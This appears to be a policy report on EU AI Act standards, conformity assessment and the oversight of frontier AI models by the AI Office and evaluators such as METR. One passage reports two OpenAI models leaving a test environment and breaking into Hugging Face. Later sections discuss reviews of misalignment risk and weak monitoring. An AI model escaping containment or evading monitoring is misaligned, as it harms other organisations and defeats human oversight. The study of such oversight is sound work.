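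Standards writers have less to build on for accuracy and robustness. Two engineers with the same equipment should get much the same result when they time how quickly a press brake stops after someone reaches into it. The result of a test of recruitment software depends on which applications the tester chooses and who decides which applicants were qualified. Software that did well on last year's applications may also do worse on this year's.

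The same standards also have to work for exam scoring, credit decisions and infusion pumps. A numerical limit that makes sense for one would be arbitrary for another. The committee can avoid this problem by requiring each provider to choose and justify a measure, but then the provider and the assessor still have to settle much of what counts as accurate enough.

Fundamental rights are the part of the AI Act least familiar to standards writers. Product standards usually deal with injuries, while the Act also protects people from harms such as discrimination. If recruitment software shortlists 12 percent of men and 10 percent of women, whether the difference is unlawful depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons. Courts normally decide such questions case by case, and a technical committee has neither the information nor the authority to settle them in advance.

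The draft of EN 18286 dealt with this partly through an annex on consulting people affected by a system. The annex was informative (non-binding), so a company could comply with the standard without following the annex. For more on the rights, the draft referred readers to an annex of prEN 18228, the unfinished risk management standard. Because the AI standards rely on each other in this way, a delay to one can make another less useful.

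Hundreds of experts take part in Joint Technical Committee 21, whose secretariat is run by the Danish standards body. National standards bodies from 34 countries can comment on its drafts. This brings in more knowledge and more interests, but the committee also has more comments to resolve before it can claim consensus.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and aimed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. According to a second summary by Longterm Wiki, the measures let them publish a standard directly after a favourable vote at the comment stage. Skipping the formal vote would save about two months, but national bodies would lose the chance to vote on the revised text. EN 18286 went through a formal vote anyway. All the other standards were still in development in October, so CEN and CENELEC will probably miss this target as well.

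### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Outsiders can see little of the committee's work before a draft opens for public comment. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes to help more people take part, says that all ongoing projects are confidential and advises anyone who wants details to contact their national standards body.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's supervision of the private standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman can investigate EU institutions such as the Commission but has no authority over private bodies. According to IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, the group objected that the standards bodies do not have to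 say who is writing the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, which she announced two days later. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, was working to involve civil society more, and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open. The headline of the press release, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions this request but not the finding in the Commission's favour.

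The decision clears the Commission of bad administration, but it does not show that the committee's membership is balanced. Secrecy is harder to defend here than in an ordinary industry committee, because a cited standard forms part of EU law and these standards will affect who gets a job or a loan. Publishing the drafters' names and meeting minutes would take the committee little time. Some participants might speak less freely, but parliamentary committees negotiate laws under closer observation.

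### Who assesses a system under Article 43

How much a missing standard matters depends on the type of system. Article 43 of the AI Act sets the procedures.

| System | Who assesses it | If the AI standards are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | Still the provider |
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body | A notified body |
| Products that always need a notified body, such as infusion pumps | The product's notified body | The same body, with less to guide it |
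| Products that manufacturers may self-assess if they apply standards, such as toys | The manufacturer | Probably a notified body |

#### Most uses in Annex III

Seven of the eight areas in Annex III always allow self-assessment: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A maker of recruitment software, for example, checks its quality system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the Act's requirements. It then confirms that how it designed the software and how it will monitor it match the documentation.

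Missing standards therefore cannot create a queue for certificates in these areas, but they do leave companies uncertain about how to comply. Two companies could measure accuracy in different ways, reach different conclusions about what is acceptable, and both declare that they comply. If an authority disagreed, neither could rely on a presumption of conformity.

Self-assessment depends on later checks by authorities, but an authority may rarely find out that a system needs checking. A qualified applicant whom hiring software ranks too low usually knows only that the employer chose somebody else. Later checks are therefore harder for such software than for a toy.

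The Commission can extend notified body assessment to these areas through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

#### Biometric systems

Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their physical features or infer their emotions. Suppose a company sells a system that compares faces in a stadium crowd with photographs of banned fans. The company can assess its own system only if it has fully applied cited standards, or common specifications, covering the requirements for high-risk systems. If these do not exist, or the company has applied them only in part, a notified body must examine its quality system and technical documentation.

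EN 18286 hardly helps this company. Almost everything it covers falls under Article 17, but self-assessment depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. If the other standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, every company with a new biometric system on the list will need an outside assessment.

Article 43 is more lenient if the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, because the notified body assesses only the restricted part, much as it does for connected devices. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

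The 2026 Regulation makes the AI Office responsible, with some exceptions, for any third-party assessment a system needs before sale if the provider built it on its own general-purpose model. The Office must give the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays, so the rule does not add any assessors.

#### AI in regulated products

An AI system built into a regulated product goes through that product's conformity assessment procedure. For example, a company that adds an AI dose controller to its infusion pump goes to a notified body for medical devices, as it would without the AI. That body must now also check whether the controller meets the AI Act's requirements and whether the provider's quality management complies with Article 17. If no AI standards have been cited in the Official Journal, the body has to assess the controller against the text of the Act.

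A missing AI standard can mean that a manufacturer needs a notified body for a product it could otherwise have assessed itself. Suppose a toy robot uses a trained model to stop before it runs into a child. Toy law lets the manufacturer assess the robot if cited toy standards cover everything relevant. Article 43(3) of the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied AI standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. If even one of those requirements has no standard or common specification, the manufacturer appears to need a notified body, even if the toy standards are complete.

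The 2026 Regulation kept this condition but added sentences that seem to conflict with it. Manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment "only because the product includes a high-risk AI system" if the product law does not require it. A toy company could argue that this lets it keep assessing its own robot without AI standards.

A manufacturer probably cannot self-assess without applying harmonised AI standards. The condition on AI standards is specific, and the legislators kept it when they rewrote the paragraph. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council also describe manufacturers as relying on harmonised standards to comply with both the product law and the AI Act, which assumes that AI standards exist. On this reading, the new sentences mean only that AI does not rule out self-assessment for a manufacturer that has applied both sets of standards. But the wording is unclear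 enough that companies and authorities may disagree until the Commission or a court explains it.

The Regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, which reduces the number of products affected. AI that only adds convenience, improves performance or checks quality no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a model that shortens waiting times for a lift would normally not count, but one that stops the doors closing on a passenger would.

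### Notified bodies for AI

Member states have probably designated few notified bodies under the AI Act, though the exact number is unclear. The rules on designating them have applied since August 2025. Less than a year later, the legislators cited delays in setting up national assessment arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. They did not adopt the list of codes that applicants must use to specify which systems they want to assess until July 2026.

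There are codes for eleven product laws, three kinds of biometric system and eight types of AI technology. A body assessing the infusion pump would need the code for medical devices and probably the one for AI that processes signals. Other codes cover images, text, generative AI and emerging technologies such as AI agents. As with medical devices, then, the number of bodies will be a poor measure of capacity.

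The EU seems to have learned something from the medical device rules, which cancelled every existing designation. Under the 2026 Regulation:

- a body can use the documents from its existing designation to support its application
- it can make a single application under the AI Act and a product law, if the product law provides for this
- a body with designations under several product laws applies only once for the AI Act
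- a body with a designation under a product law can assess AI in those products before it has an AI Act designation, if its authority has already checked its independence and its knowledge of AI.

Bodies using this last arrangement must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, their temporary power lasts 18 months and so would end at about the same time, but the article itself does not include this limit. If authorities follow the preamble, a body that applied at the deadline would have only six months to obtain its designation before the duties for AI in products begin and its clients need it.

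Small and medium-sized companies will be able to submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. This may help with incomplete files, a persistent complaint in the medical sector, but companies cannot learn from a form what level of accuracy is acceptable.

The duties for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, between the two deadlines for legacy medical devices at the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. If manufacturers submit their legacy devices late, the notified bodies that assess medical devices will have to take on a new kind of assessment when they are busiest.

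### How the EU moved the dates

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on the availability of standards and other support, such as common specifications and guidelines. For uses listed in Annex III, the duties would begin six months after the Commission decided that this support was adequate, or on 2 December 2027 at the latest. For AI in products, they would begin twelve months after that decision, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest.

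Parliament and the Council removed the link to standards and kept the two final dates.

| | Uses in Annex III | AI in products |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Law as adopted | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

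Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The Official Journal shows that the two institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July, although Parliament's briefing gives 29 May as the date of adoption. The Journal published the Regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

#### A date tied to standards or a fixed date

The Commission's idea would have spared companies from having to comply with requirements that nobody had yet explained. It would also have limited the postponement to the time the standards required, so the duties could have started early if the standards arrived quickly.

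But companies would not have known when to prepare. The maker of the recruitment software might have had only six months' notice to finish its tests and documentation. The proposal also gave companies with experts on the standards committee a reason to work slowly, because slower drafting would have postponed their own duties. Even without meaning to cause a delay, a company could have given the work a lower priority. The final dates limited this problem but did not remove it.

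Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready. To reduce this risk, the legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should ensure supporting measures are in place "in due time". This adds little, since the Commission cannot make a standards committee agree on a draft. It could adopt common specifications but has not used that power under the AI Act.

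The choice by Parliament and the Council probably made little difference to when the duties begin. Under the Commission's plan, the duties for Annex III uses could have started before December 2027 only if the Commission had declared the available help with compliance adequate by early June 2027. That was unlikely, with one standard cited by December 2026. Parliament and the Council gave up a small chance of an earlier start in exchange for certainty, which seems reasonable.

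#### Reactions to the delay

Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the extra time. From August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot, because that deadline had not changed. The case for the delay was strongest for companies that had planned to follow standards that were not yet available.

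On 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities gave a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. They supported simpler rules but were concerned about how the delay would affect people's rights, and suggested keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency. Digital rights groups, including the European network EDRi, objected more strongly and saw the wider package as a retreat from protections the EU had only just adopted.

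The critics have a good point about systems already in use. Those on the market before the new dates are exempt from most of the high-risk duties unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a type and model if the provider lawfully sold or put into service one unit before the date. A provider could therefore sell recruitment software to a single employer in November 2027 and to hundreds more in 2030 without meeting those requirements, as long as the design stayed the same.

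Legacy medical devices have a final compliance deadline. The AI Act sets one for legacy AI systems only if they are intended for public authorities, in which case providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. The sixteen-month delay for Annex III uses therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the requirements, in addition to leaving people unprotected during the delay.

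Providers of ordinary software update it often, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. But the rule gives them a reason to avoid large improvements, as with the older infusion pump that lacked an automatic clamp. Improving how the recruitment software treats women might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act. Legislators could have avoided this by setting a date, even a distant one, by which every existing system had to comply.

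#### More work before August 2028

The Regulation also gives the Commission and the standards bodies new tasks. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must identify cases where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. By 1 August 2027, it must publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules. Makers of AI medical devices may therefore not know which requirements they still have to meet until a year before their duties begin.

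The Commission must also request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. According to the preamble, these should build on cited standards under both the Act and the product laws. This could keep a medical device company from having to test and document the same thing twice. But most of the AI standards they would build on do not yet exist, and the same experts may have to write both sets.

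### What changed for machinery

The original Act would have applied most of its high-risk rules directly to AI in machinery. The 2026 Regulation moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that take effect by 2 August 2028. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation, so this change came during negotiations.

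For a bandsaw with a camera that keeps learning, the change mainly affects which law contains the requirements. The camera will need assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation anyway, and from August 2028 it will also have to meet rules that reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, human oversight and quality management. The legislators wanted protection consistent with the AI Act, so machinery makers get a single set of rules rather than an exemption.

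Machinery also leaves the scope of Article 43(3), so that paragraph can no longer take away a machine maker's right to self-assess. But the Machinery Regulation still allows self-assessment of listed machines only if cited standards cover the relevant requirements. If a press brake contains high-risk AI, those will include the new AI requirements. A company that needs a notified body in January 2027 because the cybersecurity standard is late could need one again in August 2028 because an AI standard is missing.

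Until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that follows those cited under the AI Act is presumed to conform with the corresponding machinery requirements. This spares the Commission from checking the same standard against a second law before anyone can use it, as it had to do for medical devices.

The solution works only once the AI Act standards exist, and even then it may not restore self-assessment. The AI standards are general, like the one on machinery cybersecurity. If "specific to that category" is read strictly, the press-brake maker could follow every AI standard, receive the presumption of conformity, and still have to pay for a notified body's assessment.

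## Frontier AI models and the code of practice

The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because the standards were late, but kept to its timetable for general-purpose AI models. Their providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, although nobody had started writing a harmonised standard for them. Providers instead had a code of practice, published about three weeks earlier.

A company that releases a frontier AI model in the EU assesses the model itself and can release it without involving a notified body, obtaining a certificate or waiting for approval. The AI Office can ask questions, test the model and order changes, but no law requires it to do so before release. This is closest to self-assessment, with one EU authority in charge of later checks.

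### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested each model, and to give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

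The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Article 55 then adds four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
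- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Like essential requirements, these duties leave out the detail. A company can't tell from Article 55 how many biologists should test whether its model will help with a weapon, or how much help would be too much.

### The code of practice

The AI Office started work on the code in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand organisations and individuals commented. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline but before the duties applied. The work took less than ten months, compared with an average of 6.1 years for a harmonised standard. The drafters moved faster partly because they didn't need national standards bodies to vote on the text or consultants to match each clause to the law.

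The code of practice has two short chapters, on transparency and copyright, that deal with Article 53. Its chapter on safety and security deals with Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, a company developing such a model first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and sets out what the company will do when a model reaches each one. It must then examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The company tests the model, adds safeguards, and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It explains this judgement in a report to the AI Office, normally by the day of release. If something goes wrong later, the company has two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

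The company sets its own limits, much as the infusion pump company did under ISO 14971. Two companies could therefore follow the code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a sufficient search. The drafters evidently expected a shortage of evaluators. An AI company that can't find one can still release its model, whereas a medical device maker can't sell a new device until it finds a notified body.

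By the start of August 2025, 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 and show the Commission that they have another adequate way of doing so.

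### What the code cannot provide

Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the Commission cites a harmonised standard. But only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament briefing on the Act's timeline. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it pointed companies to the code, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to standards.

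A company that follows the code has a good argument that it complies with the AI Act, but the AI Office doesn't have to presume that it does. The lack of a presumption may make little practical difference at first. The AI Office organised the drafting of the code and judged it adequate, so fining a company for following it would look odd. The presumption would matter more in a dispute over something the code leaves to the company, such as whether it set its risk limits too high.

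Even if the Commission started work on a request now, a standard that took the average time would not arrive until early 2033. One developed as quickly as EN 18286, the quality management standard for high-risk systems, would arrive in 2030. Any test written into the standard at the start would probably be obsolete by then.

The Commission has two ways to write binding detail itself but currently cannot use either. Article 41 allows common specifications only after the Commission has requested a standard, and it has not requested one for general-purpose models.

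Article 56(9) also lets the Commission adopt common rules for applying Articles 53 and 55 if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. Member state representatives would vote on the rules, which would bind every provider, including those that refused the code. The drafters met the deadline, and the Commission and member states judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025. The power therefore seems unavailable unless the AI Office later finds the code inadequate. It probably can, since the Act requires it to keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims.

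Article 56(9) is a more believable threat than common specifications have been for late standards, because the Commission would only need to conclude that its own code no longer works, without waiting for anyone else to fail. But it would have to admit that a text it had praised was inadequate, which may be why it would prefer to revise the code.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce providers' duties for the first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. The table follows the list of powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

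| Article | What the AI Office or Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it |
| 93 | Require corrective measures |
| 101 | Fine the provider |

Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The largest companies could face fines in the billions.

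Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the Office had been very cooperative until then but now expects companies to have their documentation ready, and to have signed the code or complied with its contents in another way. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says more than 30 companies received requests but dates them to 1 September. Mätzler is better placed to know the date, and the number is less certain.

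The Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Without them, it would depend heavily on what providers choose to tell it. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

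It is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident first. The Act generally excludes testing and development of a model before it is on the market. If the models were unreleased, the incident may have fallen outside Article 55 even though it harmed another company.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have done any of these things or fined a provider, but four months is too short to conclude that it won't.

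### Who can assess a frontier model

No authority designates evaluators of frontier models, so there is no official list of them. They can be roughly divided into public bodies, which have more authority, and private ones, which often have better access.

The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on research funding, industrial policy or the rules for high-risk systems. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and the Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the Office to dangerous models.

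Some governments have their own AI testing institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, probably the largest, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models before release by agreement with the companies, and neither has duties under EU law.

The best-known private evaluator is METR, an American nonprofit. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. The defence contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients.

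METR told the press that it has about 35 employees (Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Six of them now work inside Anthropic, with company equipment and office space (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Sending a team of that size to each of the six companies that signed this year's White House accord on AI would take 36 people, more than METR's whole staff.

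There are far fewer frontier developers than medical device makers, so a few hundred good evaluators might be enough. But people who can do this work can usually get jobs at the companies they would be assessing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a small community whose members move between AI companies and evaluators. It reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the companies, while others reply that former employees are best able to judge what a model can do.

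Gyges, who writes an opinion newsletter, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR takes no money from frontier labs, but it accepts valuable free access to their models. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

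The last objection seems the most serious. A manufacturer can also drop its notified body, but it must then find another before it can sell a new product that needs one. An AI company that drops its evaluators faces no comparable requirement. METR deserves credit for being open about its ties, but this openness does not make up for the lack of externally enforced independence rules.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic

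METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

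In October, METR reviewed a harder claim, that as of July 2026 Anthropic's models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims nobody had intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the exercise as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

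Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misaligned aims with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Unpublished examples also led them to think that the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested.

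The reviewers could therefore identify weak arguments and tell the public that confidential evidence was less reassuring. But with only the company's report, they could not check whether the company had left anything out or establish that the safeguards would hold. If a pump is safe only because its motor is too weak to deliver a dangerous dose, an assessor learns little about whether the safety clamp would hold in the next pump, which may have a stronger motor.

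Better access solved part of the problem. In November METR published a second pair of assessments, based on extensive private data, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of keeping it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers learned METR's opinion and how much of the supporting evidence was missing, but could not check the opinion themselves.

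A notified body would have had to grant or refuse a certificate. It could have granted one on the October findings because the risk was probably low. But EU product law requires the manufacturer to prove that its product complies, and METR thought Anthropic had not proved its case, so a strict certifier would have refused.

### Auditors before standards in the United States

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to deadlines for carrying out the AI accord they signed in September (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

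| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors up to a month before they have the standards that the auditors would check them against. The delay hardly matters, since an auditor could spend the month learning how the company works. The larger problem is that the standards are internal, so unless the companies agree on a common text, each auditor will check a company against the company's own rules.

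An auditor in that position can confirm that a company did what it promised, but has no agreed basis for judging whether its promises were good enough. Notified bodies for medical devices also started work before the Commission had cited any standards, but they had a detailed law and mature international standards to work from. The accord's nearest equivalent to an essential requirement is that controls should ensure models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways". A company could satisfy this by predicting more of its models' bad behaviour without preventing any of it.

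If the auditors are hired early, they can point out weaknesses in the controls while the company is still writing them. But an auditor who helps to design the controls will later judge their own advice. EU law forbids notified bodies from doing consultancy work that could compromise their independence, and the American auditors would need a similar rule.

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Curi reported in September that the White House wanted the companies to reach a consensus themselves. An official complained that they "haven't agreed on anything". If they still haven't agreed by February, there may be six audits that nobody can compare. Even so, Meta, which refused the EU's code in 2025, has joined the accord, so outsiders may get a view of the company that way.

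### Should frontier models need a certificate?

The main argument for certification by something like a notified body is that it would give assessors authority that evaluators now lack. Companies currently decide what evaluators can see and for how long. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' efforts are good but depend on their goodwill. If a company could not release a model without a certificate, it would have to give the assessor access. Governments could also set rules on conflicts of interest and remove assessors who broke them.

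Certification would also require models to be checked before release rather than after. This matters more for a frontier model than for a toy, which an inspector can remove from sale after a few complaints. If a model helped somebody build a biological weapon, recalling it afterwards would be of little use.

Certifying frontier models is difficult mainly because nobody knows what tests they should have to pass. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations do not measure how much a model's answers vary from one prompt to another. Without an accepted test, a certifier would have to rely on the provider's paperwork, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's breast implants. The certificate might then do harm, because the public would take it as proof of safety.

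Speed is another obstacle. METR took until May to publish its review of Anthropic's February report, and by August Anthropic had produced another report covering newer models. A certifier would have to work several times faster than medical notified bodies do, or models would be out of date by the time companies could sell them. Some people would welcome the slowdown, but if that is the aim, lawmakers would be more honest to limit releases openly than to rely on certification delays.

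EU product law concentrates on the day a product goes on sale, because a toy in the factory can't hurt a child. But AI models can be dangerous before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and METR's pilot dealt with agents that companies were using internally. A certificate required only at release would come too late for these dangers. An assessor would have to be there during training and testing, which is closer to what METR is now doing at Anthropic.

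For now, it is probably better to copy the notified bodies' legal right of access and independence rules, and to add certificates only once there is a meaningful test. In the EU, this might not need a new law for models already on the market, because the Commission could use Article 92 to appoint outside experts and send them to the providers whose answers to the August requests were least convincing. Models still in development would be harder to reach, because the Act mostly does not regulate them.

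## How far the comparison with AI holds

The record of devices and machines is a guide to AI only if the cases are alike in the ways that caused the trouble. The inference rests on three premises:

1. The AI rules use the same legal design as the older product laws.
2. The causes that made the older standards late are also present for AI.
3. Late AI standards put the same pressures on companies, certifiers and legislators.

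All three hold fairly well for high-risk AI systems, with some important differences. They hold much less well for frontier models.

### The same legal design

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the wording of the Act's first draft to the 2008 Decision, the template for EU product laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the final Act "a module within the New Legislative Framework". The Act's standards also go through the usual steps, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* shows.

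The obvious objection to the comparison is that the AI Act uses the legal form of product safety law for a different purpose. A toy standard protects children from choking, while a standard for hiring software also has to protect applicants from discrimination. The Act also puts duties on organisations that use AI, such as employers. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius say no earlier law of this type had put duties on users after a product was installed.

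These differences affect how well the design works, but they matter less for whether standards arrive on time, because that depends on the procedure, which is the same in both cases.

The comparison mostly fails for frontier models, because their providers rely on a code of practice and don't need a certificate. A late standard therefore cannot hold up a model or create a queue for certification. The older product safety laws are still relevant to one problem, how to assess a product when nobody agrees on the test.

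### The same causes of delay

Smith sees the late AI standards as part of a "well-established pattern" that includes medical devices, connected devices and cement. But some of the usual causes of delay were weaker for AI. The Commission sent its request before the AI Act was final, and it took only three months to check and cite EN 18286. The other AI standards were late before they reached that check, so most of the delay must have come from drafting.

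Standards are probably harder to draft for AI because the committees have fewer established methods to draw on. Device standards mostly updated known methods, such as those in ISO 14971. Smith points out that the AI request covers areas with "no existing state of the art". A company in one of those areas can't appeal to generally accepted practice, as device makers did.

Connected devices are a closer comparison than medical devices here. EN 18031 also covered requirements that had no harmonised standard, and the committees finished it about two years after the request. So standards for a new subject don't have to take six years. But security engineers already agreed on a lot, such as that a home camera should have a password, while there is much less agreement on what makes an AI system accurate enough.

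#### What "accurate" means

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. If two people in every thousand had melanoma, an app that told everyone they were healthy would be right 99.8 percent of the time and would miss every cancer.

The researchers identify four choices behind any such figure: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what score is good enough. Plain accuracy, for instance, gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. A developer who catches more cancers by having the app flag more doubtful cases will usually send more healthy people to a doctor. Engineers cannot use more careful measurement to decide how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth.

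The accuracy standard in preparation, prEN 18229-2, is meant to explain how to select, measure and document such figures. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the four choices largely to the provider, because standards committees usually avoid hard questions of value. If they are right, companies lose less practical help when the accuracy standard is late than when a device standard is late, though the legal effects are the same.

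#### Harm to rights

Physical injury is easier to detect and define than discrimination by hiring software. If an infusion pump empties a whole bag of morphine into a patient's vein, nobody disputes that the patient has been harmed. But fundamental rights are often undetermined and open to different interpretations, as *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out.

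This difference is partly one of degree. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that even technical safety standards contain value judgements about how much risk is acceptable. The pump company made such a judgement when it decided to tolerate one free-flow accident per million infusions. But it could at least count the accidents afterwards and check whether it had stayed within its limit.

Researchers are also developing ways to assess effects on rights. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) cites several, and a review comparing ten such assessments for AI systems. A standards committee has material to work from, but the variety suggests that it has no agreed starting point comparable to ISO 14971.

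### The same pressures

The queue for medical device certificates had passed 6,000 applications by October 2022. Most high-risk AI could not face a similar queue because providers assess it themselves. Only biometric systems and AI in certain products could, but the delays could still be serious for the companies that make them if few notified bodies are ready.

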